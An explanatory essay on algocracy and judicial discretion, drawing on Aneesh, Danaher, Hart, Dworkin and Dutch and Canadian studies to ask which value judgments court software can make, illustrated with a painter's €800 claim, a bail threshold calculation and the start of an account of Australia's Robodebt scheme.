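# Algocracy and judicial discretion: which value judgments machines may make, and how humans and machines can share decisions

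## What algocracy is and how far a decision can be automated

Algocracy is a system of governance in which computer algorithms structure and constrain what the people inside it can do. An algorithm is a set of step-by-step instructions for turning inputs into an output. Tax offices use algorithms to pick returns for audit, immigration services to sort applications, and courts to anonymise documents, to help judges with research and, in the United States, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The term covers all of these uses and is neutral, since an algocratic court might be better or worse than the court it replaced.

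Courts are a hard case because only part of a judge's work is calculation. Working out the interest on a debt is arithmetic, but deciding whether a builder took reasonable care is a value judgment, a judgment about what is good, fair, reasonable or more important that the facts alone do not settle. The law leaves judges room for such judgments, and lawyers call that room discretion. How much discretion judges keep once algorithms structure their work depends a good deal on what kind of algorithm the court uses and at what point in the process a human takes part.

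### Where the word comes from

The sociologist A. Aneesh coined "algocracy" in the early 2000s while studying offshore office work, not courts, according to a biography on the Berggruen Institute's *Aneesh Aneesh* page. *Technologically Coded Authority* (Aneesh 2002) draws on about 50 formal interviews, and roughly as many informal ones, with programmers and executives at some 20 firms in the United States and India. The Indian firms did software-enabled work for American corporations. Managers could not supervise workers on another continent in person, and Aneesh concluded that much of the order in the work came from the software instead.

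Aneesh's example is a bank teller filling in a form on a screen. She cannot type an address into the phone number field. Nobody has to forbid it or punish her for trying, because the form leaves her no other way of doing the job. He contrasted this with two older ways of governing an organisation. A bureaucracy works through offices and written rules, and people have to accept the authority of those rules. Surveillance makes people visible to a watcher, so they behave as though someone were always looking. Code needs less acceptance than a bureaucracy does because it removes the alternatives in advance.

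In a later article, *Global Labor* (2009), Aneesh compared algocracy with bureaucracy and the market. Prices steer conduct in a market, legal rules in a bureaucracy, and programming in an algocracy. These are ideal types, and real institutions mix them. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, a later essay on machine learning, describes algorithms that sort people into classes as a bureaucracy does and also adjust themselves through feedback, somewhat as a market does. A court that installs new software likewise remains a bureaucracy, with its judges, clerks and rules of procedure, but the software adds another layer of control.

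The teller still talks to the customer, enters the data and, if the bank lets her, approves the transaction. In Aneesh's original case of algocracy, therefore, humans do the work and software determines how they can do it.

The word "algocracy" entered political philosophy mainly through John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), which was concerned with public decisions in legislation, regulation and trials. Danaher defined algocracy as a governance system "organised and structured on the basis of computer-programmed algorithms". In his account, the algorithms collect and arrange the data on which people base decisions, and help to process that data and pass it through the system. This constrains how the people in the system deal with each other, with the data and with the wider public. Such a system may run by itself, partly by itself, or with humans supervising and contributing throughout.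 Danaher argued that the growth of these systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, but he kept that argument out of the definition, and he thought that algocratic systems could have many good qualities.

*Algocracy in the Judiciary* (Flórez Rojas, 2025) opens with a definition that sounds narrower than the wide sense: the delegation of judicial decision-making to algorithmic systems. But its fuller account places courts on a spectrum from legal research tools to fully automated rulings. The wide sense is better for courts because software can determine the outcome of a case without issuing a decision, and a definition limited to delegated decisions would miss this.

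### Neighbouring ideas

Algocracy differs from technocracy, which is government by technical experts or by their methods. A central bank whose economists set interest rates is technocratic, even if they do their sums on paper. Whether a decision is algocratic depends on the machinery used to make it, whatever expertise guides it. Algocracy and technocracy often occur together, but a legislature with no experts in it could order a court to use a crude automatic formula, and the result would be algocratic without being technocratic in any serious sense.

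Epistocracy is a closer relative. Estlund (2003), in *Why Not Epistocracy?*, took the name from the Greek word for knowledge and applied it to a form of government in which the wise, or "the knowers", rule. The argument for it is that if some political outcomes are better than others, and some citizens are better at finding them, there is a reason to leave the decisions to those citizens. Danaher modelled his own argument on Estlund's discussion because people may favour algorithms for the same reason, that they seem likelier to get the right answer. But an algocracy, unlike an epistocracy, may have no group of people in authority, or none that understands the whole system.

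One could object that some group is always in control, since somebody writes the software. A review of Aneesh's 2006 book, *A. Aneesh, Virtual Migration*, describes control as flowing both to computers and to the people who program and run them. On that view, algocracy is epistocracy with programmers as the knowers. Danaher grants that this looks right at first glance, but he answers that a system may grow beyond what even its builders understand, and that if they do understand it, rule by programmers is little comfort. His first point is plausible for large systems that many teams have assembled over years. It is much weaker for a short program that adds interest to a debt, because whoever wrote the formula settled the result.

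Danaher used "algocracy" to describe "a more mundane (and extant) phenomenon" than artificial agents seizing government and running it for their own ends. For example, a ministry buys a system, a court adopts it, and officials go on working within it. This matters even if the machine has no aims of its own.

### One claim, with the human in, on and out of the loop

Algocracy covers so many kinds of system that it helps to distinguish them by what humans still have to do. The usual terms come from the debate about military drones, where writers distinguish between weapons that fire only on human command, weapons that fire by themselves under human oversight, and weapons that fire without oversight. Danaher applied these distinctions to governance.

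Suppose a house painter sues a homeowner for €800. The homeowner admits that he did the work and that she has not paid. Her defence is that he owed her reasonable care and skill, and that he left streaks all over the hallway.

With a human in the loop, the court's software checks that the painter filed in time, adds the interest and drafts an order for payment. The homeowner owes nothing under the draft until a judge acts on it, and the judge is free to discard it and write the opposite.

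With a human on the loop, the software issues the order itself. A judge supervises, perhaps by watching a list of the day's orders on a screen, and may stop any of them, but an order takes effect even if the judge hasn't looked at it.

With the human out of the loop, the software issues the order and sends it for enforcement without a judge. The homeowner may have a right to appeal to a human, but only after the order binds her.

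A fully automated decision is one with legal force that no human makes or approves before it takes effect. This includes the out-of-the-loop order and any on-the-loop order that the supervising judge never looked at. The second case is easy to overlook because a court could truthfully claim to have human oversight while a machine decided nearly every case.

Danaher's example of tax enforcement shows how easily the meanings of "in the loop" and "on the loop" shift. His on-the-loop system continuously combs through data and issues recommendations, warrants or summonses, but human agents then choose whether to follow them. By the drone definitions, those agents seem to be in the loop, since a summons that nobody acts on does nothing to the taxpayer. His in-the-loop system requires a person only at the start, to ask the algorithm to select targets for audit. The labels are less informative than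 knowing at what point a person must act and what happens to the citizen if that person does nothing.

### Why supporting a decision shades into making it

Lawyers and designers often rely on a simpler distinction between decision support and the decision itself. Decision support is a score, summary, recommendation or draft that a human is free to reject before deciding. The distinction is clear in theory but hard to maintain in a working court.

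A judge who has three hours to review 200 drafts like the painter's can spend 54 seconds on each. The judge still signs every order and so remains in the loop. But nobody can read a claim, a defence and a set of photographs of a hallway in 54 seconds, so the signature shows little more than that the software produced a draft. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output because the machine is usually right, makes careful review less likely even when the judge has more time.

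Reviewing a machine's recommendation takes understanding as well as time. Danaher uses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's distinction between interpretable systems, whose workings people can reduce "to a human language explanation", and non-interpretable ones, which rely on factors too complex for people to follow. A judge who receives a recommendation from a non-interpretable system may be formally free to reject it but not know what to check. The judge must then either trust the recommendation or decide the whole case afresh, which makes the recommendation pointless.

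Software can also settle a case before a judge sees it or any recommendation is made, which Aneesh's bank teller illustrates better than the drones do. Imagine that the homeowner must answer the claim through an online form that offers three defences: she has already paid, she never ordered the work, or the painter has the wrong person. The form has no box for bad work, so she picks the nearest one. The judge finds that she did order the work, and the painter wins. A human made that decision with ample time, but never considered whether the painter took reasonable care, because whoever designed the form had left that question out.

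Sometimes a rule outside the software turns decision support into decision-making. Suppose a program estimates that the painter has an 82% chance of winning. If the judge sees that figure and then hears the case, the program is only supporting the decision. If the court adopts a rule that any claimant above 80% automatically gets an order, the same program with the same output is now deciding cases, and an inspector who examined only the program would find no difference.

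### Three kinds of system

How much a judge can check also depends on how the software arrives at its output. Three kinds of system matter for courts, and each would process the painter's claim differently.

The oldest kind of automation uses coded rules. A programmer writes a legal rule as instructions, such as "if the claimant filed within the time limit and the defendant has not paid, order payment with interest." The system takes in facts in a fixed form, such as dates, amounts and yes-or-no answers, and produces a definite result that is always the same for the same facts. For example, nine months' interest on €800 at an annual rate of 5% is €30, and anyone can check the calculation. A person with access to the code can follow every step and compare it with the statute.

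That advantage is real but limited. Danaher notes that writing an algorithm means translating a task into steps and the steps into code, and that the translator's biases can enter along the way. Trade secrecy may keep the code from the people it affects. "Reasonable care and skill" is also hard to translate into code. The programmer has to leave the question to a human or replace it with something countable, such as a rule that the defence fails unless the homeowner uploads photographs within 14 days. People can inspect such a rule, but it is a different test from the one set by law.

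A statistical score is derived from past cases rather than from a rule that someone wrote. Developers give a learning program many of these cases with their outcomes, and the program finds which features went together with which results. For a new case, the system takes in the same features (the size of the claim, the type of contract, whether the defendant has a lawyer) and produces a number. Some American courts use scores of this general kind to estimate the risk of reoffending, although the simplest are little more than a checklist with points.

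A person can list the features and weights in a simple model, but even the developers of a complex one may be unable to explain why a given case received its score, and they then have to rely on testing how often the scores turn out right. Danaher adds that when machine-learning specialists call a model interpretable, they often mean interpretable to other specialists, which does little to help the homeowner. Even a fully open model is limited to the information that was recorded. A score of 82% reflects how often claimants won in past cases that resembled this one on the recorded features, so the state of the hallway did not affect the score if nobody recorded it.

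Language models, the newest of the three, are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, then trained further to follow instructions. A language model can process the file more or less as the parties wrote it, including the contract, the homeowner's angry email and the painter's reply. On request, it can summarise the dispute or draft a whole judgment, with findings of fact and a paragraph on why the streaks do or do not amount to a lack of reasonable care. Flórez Rojas reports that recent rulings show a growing dependence on such tools among judges.

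For the first time, a machine's output has the form of a value judgment with reasons attached. A judge can inspect those reasons as she would a junior colleague's draft, checking whether the cited cases exist and whether the argument holds. She can also read the instruction the model received and run the model again to see whether the answer changes, as it sometimes does. But she cannot tell from the draft whether the stated reasons produced the conclusion. The model generated both through the same long calculation over billions of learned numbers, and the paragraph about the streaks is part of that calculation's output, not a record of how it was done.

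This changes the problem of opacity, which means that the people affected by a decision cannot understand or examine the grounds for it. When Danaher wrote in 2016, people typically worried about systems that gave a result without an explanation. A language model gives as much explanation as anyone asks for, but the explanation may be fluent and legally literate while being inaccurate about what drove the result. This is not obviously an improvement, because someone who receives only a number can at least tell that the reasons are missing.

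Courts can also combine the three. A language model might sort the homeowner's free-text reply into the categories that coded rules require, and a score might then determine which disputes go to a judge. Danaher observed that new algorithms usually sit on top of older ones, so the output comes from all of them together. The combined system is at least as hard to examine as its most opaque part, so a court that publishes only the coded rules applied at the end has not shown the homeowner why she lost.

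Although the painter's case involves only €800, it raises questions for every court that uses such systems. Can a machine judge whether he took reasonable care, or can it only calculate the interest? If it can judge reasonable care, should a court let it? If the judge looks at the photographs and disagrees with the machine, which assessment should prevail?

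## What judicial discretion and value judgments are

A judge's discretion can be room to choose between outcomes or to judge how a standard applies. A judge who may set a fine anywhere from €100 to €1,000 has discretion over the amount. The judge in the painter's case has a less obvious kind. No statute gives her a range of outcomes, but she has to decide how much care was enough to meet the standard of "reasonable care and skill".

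Discretion often comes with a value judgment, but each can occur without the other. A judge who picks between two equally convenient hearing dates has discretion and hardly needs any values to use it. A newspaper columnist who thinks an offender's sentence is too light has made a value judgment, but has no discretion over the sentence.

The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart tried to define discretion in a 1956 talk at Harvard, which the *Harvard Law Review* published after his death as *Discretion* (2013). He began by asking, among other things, whether a legal system must tolerate discretion and which values it threatens. As Dajović explains in *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited*, Hart looked at how people ordinarily use the word. A guest who takes a martini because she prefers it to sherry makes a choice but exercises no discretion. Neither does someone who stands up for the national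 anthem, since a clear rule requires it. Hart's next example was a hostess giving her first dinner party, who must decide whether to lay the old silver knives, which look lovely on a white tablecloth but are heavy and not very sharp. No rule settles the question, and her own liking for silver would be a poor reason to give a guest who can't cut his meat.

For Hart, a choice counts as an exercise of discretion only if some principle that deserves rational approval can justify it. Shaw, who found Hart's talk in Harvard's archives, described this view in *H.L.A. Hart's Lost Essay* (2013) as a middle ground between choosing arbitrarily and applying a definite rule. By Hart's definition, a program that drew sentences at random from the permitted range would not exercise discretion, even if every sentence were lawful.

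Hart also distinguished express from tacit discretion. Discretion is express when lawmakers openly give it, as when they let an official grant fishing licences or tell a court to decide by "due care" or "the best interests of the child". It is tacit when nobody has granted it but the rule turns out to allow more than one result. A software designer can easily miss tacit discretion because nothing in the statute's text indicates where it exists.

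### A clear core and an uncertain margin

Tacit discretion arises because general words don't settle every case. Hart's best-known example, from a 1958 passage reprinted on Harvard's *Legal Theory* pages, is a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that every general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. He called this feature of rules open texture in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*. Someone classifying a toy car can only ask whether it resembles the clear cases closely enough in the respects that matter, and the rule doesn't list those respects.

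Lon Fuller, who debated Hart, doubted that words could settle even the clear cases. He imagined a group of patriots who want to set up a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is not obvious that the rule excludes it. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, takes Fuller to have claimed that a rule's language could never determine a legal outcome by itself. That seems too strong, since no one needs to consider what parks are for to see that the rule excludes a bus. But Hart later partly agreed with Fuller, accepting that a rule's obvious purpose can settle what its words leave open. A program that only matches words to objects would correctly classify the truck as a vehicle without checking whether the rule's purpose requires excluding it.

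Hart gave two reasons why better drafting would not remove the need for discretion. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not decided what they want in the cases they failed to foresee. In his example, the legislators who banned vehicles from a park had cars and buses in mind, and they decided that quiet mattered more than driving. They never considered whether quiet matters more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, so there is no existing answer to look up.

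Computing power helps with only one of these difficulties. A machine might list millions of possible cases in advance, including ones with toy cars, but someone would still have to decide how much quiet to give up in each.

One way to avoid the question is to take a feature of the clear cases, such as having a motor, and treat it as the whole test. Hart called this formalism and complained that it settles future cases "in the dark". The motor test keeps out both the toy car and an electric wheelchair, whether or not anyone would have wanted that. The coded rule that the homeowner must upload photographs within 14 days is also formalism. Such rules are at least predictable, and Hart did not dismiss that. He thought every legal system has to trade certainty against the freedom to settle issues when they come up.

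Fixed rules work well where one feature nearly always outweighs the rest. Hart's example is killing. Few circumstances change anyone's view of it, so the law can forbid it and list the exceptions, such as self-defence. A fixed rule about which side of the road to drive on works for a different reason. It hardly matters which side the law picks, as long as it picks one. Fixed rules are harder to write for how much care people must take, because the burden of a precaution depends on the circumstances. Stopping, looking and listening before a crossing is a tiny burden for a driver, unless he is rushing someone to hospital who is bleeding to death.

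### Dworkin's three senses of discretion

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, a persistent critic of Hart, thought people used the word "discretion" in three senses. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare set them out with examples.

In a weak sense, a person has discretion when she cannot apply a standard mechanically and has to use judgment. For example, an officer might order a sergeant to choose his most experienced soldiers. The sergeant has to decide what counts as experience, but the order still binds him, and he would be wrong to pick new recruits.

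In another weak sense, discretion means having the last word. A baseball umpire rules that a runner reached second base before the ball did, and nobody can overturn the ruling.

A person has discretion in the strong sense when the authority that granted it sets no standard for the decision. For example, an officer might tell a sergeant to pick five men and give no further instructions. The sergeant may choose stupidly or spitefully, but whichever five he picks, he has obeyed the order.

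Hart had already distinguished having the last word from being free of standards. In his example, once the players of a game appoint an official scorer, the score is whatever he says it is, but he still has a scoring rule to apply and can apply it badly. If the only rule were that his word decides the score, they would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". A court could create the same situation by treating a program's output as correct by definition. Nobody could then complain that the program misjudged the painter's work, because the court would have no standard of care apart from the output.

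### Whether hard cases have right answers

Dworkin accepted that judges have discretion in both weak senses, but unlike Hart, he denied that they have it in the strong sense.

Hart thought that existing law will always leave some cases open, and that in those cases the judge makes new law. She must not do so arbitrarily, but must have general reasons and decide as a conscientious legislator would, by her own beliefs and values. Another judge could lawfully reach the opposite decision. Hart placed this view between what he called the Nightmare, in which judges always make the law up, and the Noble Dream, in which they never do.

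Dworkin held that there is no gap, because the law includes not only statutes and precedents but also the principles that best fit them and best justify them morally. In 1889 a New York court heard the case of a young man who had murdered his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance under the will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused his claim on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. For Dworkin that principle was already part of the law, so the grandson had never been entitled to the inheritance. He thought that other hard cases also have a right answer, and that the judge's task is to find it. He imagined a judge with superhuman powers, Hercules, who could work out a justification for the entire legal system.

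The disagreement is therefore about what the law contains. If it contains only what legislatures, courts and custom have laid down, it will leave some cases unsettled, but if it also contains the best justification of all that material, it may settle every case.

Hart replied that legal principles can conflict. A judge with a respectable principle on each side has to choose between them, unless the law also includes a complete ranking of its principles, and he saw no reason to expect one. He agreed that judges still consult the law and reason by analogy when the rules don't settle a case, but he thought this only postpones the choice. Dworkin could answer that Hercules would find the ranking, but Hercules is imaginary, and able judges who look for the ranking reach different ones. Hart's argument seems stronger on this point. Dworkin is more convincing about how judging looks to the people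 involved, since lawyers do argue as though their client were already entitled to win.

Dworkin also objected that judges who make law are usually unelected and apply their new law to people who acted before it existed. Hart answered that judges make law only for the dispute in front of them and that a legislature can normally repeal the result. He also argued that the new law does not unfairly surprise the parties to an unsettled case, because they had no settled law to rely on.

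If Hart is right, a machine cannot be accurate about an open question of law, because there is no correct answer for its output to match. Its developers could measure how often it agrees with most judges, but a high rate of agreement would not make its answers correct. The main issue is then who has the authority to choose. Hart's defence of judges also applies poorly to software, because a program used by every court in a country would make the same choice in thousands of disputes at once.

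Dworkin's view seems to leave more room for machines, because if right answers exist, a machine might find them. But to match Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, a computer trained on every reported case would also have to judge which principles justify the law best. This is a value judgment even if it has a right answer. There is also no list of right answers to test the machine against. A developer who trains a system on past judgments trains it on what judges decided, including the cases that, on Dworkin's own theory, they got wrong.

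Hart made a related point against theorists who thought law was only a prediction of what courts will do. A player who calls out the score is applying the scoring rule, as the scorer does, rather than guessing what the scorer will announce. The program that gave the painter an 82% chance of winning predicted what the court would announce, and even a good prediction of that kind is not a judgment about his work.

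### The judgments inside one case

Whichever philosopher is right, most cases involve both value judgment and arithmetic. With a few complications added, the painter's claim for €800 involves eight kinds of judgment.

| Kind of judgment | Example from the painter's case | Value judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact | Are there streaks on the hallway walls? | No |
| Predicting | Would he repair them if the court gave him two weeks? | No |
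| Calculating | What is nine months' interest on €800 at 5% a year? | No |
| Classifying under an evaluative term | Do the streaks show a lack of reasonable care? | Usually |
| Weighing interests | May his expert inspect the hallway when the homeowner wants no strangers in her house? | Yes |
| Fixing an amount | How much should the court take off the €800? | Partly |
| Making an exception for fairness | He filed a day late because he was in hospital. Does the claim go ahead? | Yes |
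| Developing the law | Does a painter who uses a spraying robot owe the same care as one with a brush? | Yes |

The borders between these are less firm than they look in a table. Whether there are streaks is a question of fact, but the judge also has to know how sure to be before finding that there are. Criminal courts demand far more certainty than civil courts, largely because lawyers think it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. That is a value judgment, though one settled in law long before the trial. Predictions raise the same problem, because someone has to define a successful repair before anyone can estimate the chance of one.

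Hart pointed out that even very vague standards have obvious cases at the extremes. If the law requires a utility to charge a "fair rate", everyone would agree that an extortionate price is unfair, and so is one too low for any company to stay in business. Likewise, a painter who paints over the light switches has not taken reasonable care. A machine could learn to sort cases like these without settling anything controversial. The disputes are about the cases in between, where Hart thought the most anyone could offer was a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests.

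Applying the "best interests of the child" standard requires both prediction and value judgment. A judge choosing between two homes may need to predict in which one a girl would do better at school. The judge must also decide whether doing better at school matters more than the girl living with her brother, which school records can't settle.

Decisions about money and punishment also mix calculation with value judgment. If a plasterer would charge €200 to fix the hallway, taking €200 off the bill is close to arithmetic, but taking off another €50 for the homeowner's annoyance requires a value judgment. Setting a prison sentence involves even less arithmetic because there is no repair price to start from.

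A fairness exception can also turn into new law. Judges bound by an earlier case may narrow its rule by finding a relevant difference, or widen it by dropping a restriction. Hart held that nobody can list all the possible differences in advance. If one court excuses the painter's late filing and the next court follows it, the exception becomes a rule for people who file late because they are in hospital.

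*Assistive AI for Augmenting Human Decision-Making* (Gyöngyössy, Török and colleagues, 2024) accepts automated decisions where regulation provides a way to verify legality, but sees less support for replacing the judge where a judgment comes from considering values. The paper states this view more than it argues for it. The distinction is attractive but hard to apply, because even an €800 dispute about a hallway can involve both kinds of decision.

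### A bail decision in numbers

Prediction and value judgment are hardest to separate when a single number seems to express both. In a bail decision, a judge chooses whether to release a defendant until trial or hold him in jail. Courts and correctional agencies in the United States and Britain use risk scores to support decisions of this kind, according to Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018), in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*. They explain that many programs that sort people or things into two classes first compute a score and then compare it with a cut-off. Someone has to set that cut-off before the program is used. Moving it reduces one kind of error and increases the other, and the two may not be equally bad. In a spam filter, deleting a real email may be worse than letting some junk through.

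A simple version for bail needs three quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the defendant does some harm if the judge releases him, *H* the weight she gives to that harm, and *D* the weight she gives to detaining him. Release has an expected loss of *pH*, and detention has a certain loss of *D*. If she wants the lower expected loss, she detains him when *pH* is greater than *D*, which means when *p* is greater than the threshold *D/H*.

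Suppose *D* is 1 and the software puts a defendant's risk at 12%. If *H* is 5, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. The expected harm is 0.6, which is less than 1, so the judge releases him. If *H* is 20, the threshold drops to 5% and the expected harm is 2.4, so the judge keeps him in jail. Two judges could agree on every fact about this man and fully trust the 12% estimate, but disagree about whether to release him because they disagree about how bad the harm is compared with jail.

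If the score is accurate, about 12 of a hundred defendants like him would do harm and 88 would not. A judge who sets *H* at 20 counts the harm from releasing everyone as 240, against 100 for jailing everyone, so she jails all hundred, including the 88. A judge who sets *H* at 5 counts the harm from releasing everyone as 60, so she releases all hundred and accepts what the 12 will do. The decision changes when *H* is about 8.3, and more data about defendants cannot determine whether *H* should be above or below that number.

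Better predictions could make the disagreement matter less. If the software could identify the 12, both judges would jail those 12 and release everyone else. The value judgment matters so much here because the software cannot distinguish between these hundred people.

*D* can also differ between defendants. Suppose the defendant is a single father who would lose his job and his flat, so the judge sets *D* at 3. With *H* still at 20, the threshold is 15%, and at 12% he is now released. A court that applies one cut-off to everybody has in effect decided that jail harms everybody equally.

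Even *p* is not purely factual. As Scantamburlo and colleagues note, the system's designers usually choose which features describe a person and which classes the program can assign. If they count both a missed hearing and an assault as "harm", a weight of 20 may be far too high for the missed hearing and too low for the assault. The error rates they measured in testing will also apply to new defendants only if those defendants come from the same sort of population as the earlier ones.

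The formula allows only two outcomes, although a judge can often release someone on conditions, such as a curfew. It also omits desert, meaning what a person deserves for what he has done. This omission would be even more obvious if the formula were used in sentencing, where two people who committed the same robbery together could get very different sentences because one of them is 19 and statistically more likely to reoffend.

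The formula also has no term for the presumption of innocence, the principle that the law treats an accused person as innocent until a court convicts him. Suppose a man charged with burglary and his neighbour, whom nobody has accused of anything, both have a 12% chance of doing harm in the next few months. With the same weights, the formula gives the same result for both, so it justifies jailing either both or neither. Hardly anyone would accept that. A defender of the formula could raise *D* for everyone whom no court has convicted, and legal theorists have proposed more elaborate formulas for balancing rights. But however high *D* is, a large enough *H* would still justify jail, so raising *D* does not capture the belief that the state may not lock people up merely for what they might do.

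## Where discretion goes when a decision is automated

Supporters and critics of automation often agree that it abolishes discretion. A speed camera cannot make an exception for a driver taking someone to hospital, which supporters call fair and critics call heartless. A rival view is that discretion moves to whoever designs the system, since somebody had to decide that the camera would not make that exception. Government agencies provide the most evidence, because some have been automating decisions in bulk for decades.

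### From street level to system level

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how two areas of Dutch government went from paper files to almost complete automation. The paper starts from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's idea of a street-level bureaucrat, an official who deals with citizens in person and has substantial discretion over benefits or penalties. The officials who awarded Dutch student grants had wide discretion. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he decided the student could pay for his own education.

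The student grants office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first only to store records and print decisions. But automating one step forced the office to standardise the steps before it. A template for decision letters requires a fixed list of possible decisions, and a fixed list requires the same information about every applicant. By the early 1980s the computer proposed each decision and the official, in practice, pressed a button to accept it. A 1986 statute spelled out the assessment in detail, and from then on staff mostly typed in forms. A person considered an application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. In the next stage, the system-level bureaucracy, students enter their own data, computers fetch the rest from other agencies, and staff maintain software instead of handling cases.

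Their other example, traffic fines, is closer to the courts. Until 1990, Dutch law treated traffic offences as crimes. A police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge decided what to do with drivers who still refused to pay. That year the legislature moved traffic offences into administrative law, and cameras and computers took over most of the work. Driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit now carried the same fine whatever the circumstances. The new law also removed prosecutors' power to reduce a fine when a traffic sign was missing.

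In these agencies, discretion over individual cases mostly disappeared. The software designers did not inherit the prosecutor's power to hear about a missing sign, because they never meet the driver. Instead, they gained the power to settle what vague terms mean for everybody at once. Bovens and Zouridis compare this to drafting the rules themselves, and so see it mainly as a problem of political control. The designers of the student grant system, for example, wrote their interpretation of the travel expenses scheme into code, and an administrative court rejected it. A designer's reading of the law can therefore be as open to challenge as an official's, provided somebody notices it and sues.

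Bovens and Zouridis limited their claims to agencies that make thousands of routine decisions and expressly excluded judges. They expected automation to go further where the law has an if-then structure than where it only lists interests for an official to weigh. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) later reported that computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and about 90% of decisions on 11 million yearly tax returns. Software also often selected the cases that people still decided.

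However, the same study cites research in which inspectors who had to work with enforcement software behaved strategically to protect their discretion. Other researchers found that front-line staff kept some room for interpretation, which computerisation had hidden rather than moved. Formal authority did not move either, since a minister or senior manager still had to approve the engineers' proposals. But a manager who approves dozens of small technical changes may not realise that one of them affects who gets a benefit.

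### Why an algorithm has no discretion of its own

McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, argued that discretion cannot move into the machine itself. In Canadian administrative law, which McCann was writing about, discretion includes not only a set of options but also duties to keep an open mind, to avoid bias and whim, and to form one's own opinion on the facts of the case. A program that gives varied or unpredictable answers does not meet these duties, because the variation does not come from reconsidering anything. McCann holds that a program would lack discretion even if nobody could tell its decisions apart from an official's, because it would reach them by a different process. This is close to Hart's view that a choice counts as discretion only if it has a rational justification.

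Vancouver's rules on dogs illustrate McCann's distinction between decisions a program can make and those that take judgment. An owner who supplies the required details and pays the fee gets a licence, so a program can issue one without any loss. The city also requires muzzles for dogs with a known propensity to attack without provocation, and deciding which dogs those are takes judgment.

McCann argues that if the algorithm has no discretion, people have to exercise it somewhere around the algorithm. They do so when they decide whether to use one, select and design it, prepare its input, and interpret its output.

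Automation also changes the relations between legislators, officials, engineers and applicants. Legislators often leave a term vague on purpose and expect officials to work out its meaning as they deal with the public. An official who used to read an applicant's letter may now see only what the software has extracted from it. The engineers have settled what the vague term means without ever seeing what happens to the applicant, and the official who does see it may feel that somebody else made the decision. So the applicant gets a decision that no human has really committed to. The agency has also cut down a discretion that the legislature wanted it to use. Canadian courts call this fettering, and it can be a reason to set a decision aside.

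McCann accepts algorithms as tools. If software recommends that an animal shelter approve an adoption, an employee who checks the form for anything unusual, finds nothing and follows the recommendation has still exercised discretion. The employee no longer exercises discretion if the shelter demands so many decisions a day that nobody could keep up without accepting the recommendations. The judge with 54 seconds for each draft order is in the same position.

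The argument is strongest for coded rules and statistical scores, whose criteria are set before the case arises. It is less convincing for a language model, which can change its draft after reading that the painter was in hospital, even if no programmer planned for hospital stays. McCann can still object that nobody takes responsibility for the draft until a human adopts it, but that is a separate objection, which would apply however flexible the machine became.

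### The choices inside the software

If claimants with a predicted chance of winning above 80% get an automatic order and everyone else gets a hearing, the designers must choose what the software predicts before the first claim arrives. For the painter claiming €800, "winning" could mean that a judge would find for him, that the judgment would survive an appeal, or that he deserves the money. Court records can supply the first and sometimes the second, but not the third. The developers will probably predict what a judge would do, and the court will then treat that prediction as a measure of what the painter deserves.

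Somebody also has to decide which past decisions count as correct. Suppose the records contain 1,000 claims by tradespeople. In 620 of them the customer never replied, so the claimant won by default. Customers defended the other 380, and claimants won 190 of those. If the developers count every case, claimants won 81% of the time. If they count only the defended cases, the figure is 50%. If nothing else distinguishes one claim from another, the painter gets an automatic order under the first method but a hearing under the second. A default judgment is legally valid, but it is weak evidence that the work was done properly.

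The next choice is how seriously to treat each kind of error. A wrong order makes the homeowner pay for careless work, while an unnecessary hearing wastes the time of the judge and both parties.

The cut-off should follow from those weights, as it did in the bail example. An automatic order for a claimant with an 80% chance of deserving to win has a one in five chance of being wrong. If hearings always reach the right answer, an 80% cut-off therefore makes sense when a wrong order is five times as bad as a hearing. If it is 20 times as bad, the cut-off should be 95%. In practice, a court manager might pick 80% because the judges have time for only so many hearings. The manager has then treated a wrong order against the homeowner as five times as bad as a hearing, quite possibly without considering her interests.

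Finally, somebody chooses what information to leave out, such as the state of the hallway. Leaving information out is sometimes the right choice. A court might exclude postcodes so that the software does not treat people from poor districts as likely to lose.

In a court that bought such a system, these choices would probably fall to the following people.

| Choice | Who would probably make it | What the homeowner could do about it |
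|---|---|---|
| What to predict | Developers, within the terms of the court's contract | Very little, since nothing in her own file would mention it |
| Which past decisions count as correct | Data analysts | Challenge it with an expert, if the court releases the data |
| How bad each error is | Often nobody, at least explicitly | Ask the court for a written policy, if it has one |
| Where the cut-off lies | Court managers | Object to the number, if the court publishes it |
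| What to leave out | Developers and whoever designed the court's forms | Raise the missing fact on appeal |

An appeal might get her money back, but the next homeowner would face the same software. The choice can also be harder to find than it looks in the table. Zouridis and colleagues reported that in the Dutch child benefit and tax systems, even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the software, because programmers had been adding to it for years.

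### Robodebt and the division by 26

In Australia, officials hid a legal decision in a single step of arithmetic. Robodebt, a scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, began in 2015, paused in early 2017 and then ran until 2019. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked. The software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. It then compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. Where the average was higher, the agency invited the person to prove that she had not under-reported, and demanded repayment if she failed to do so.

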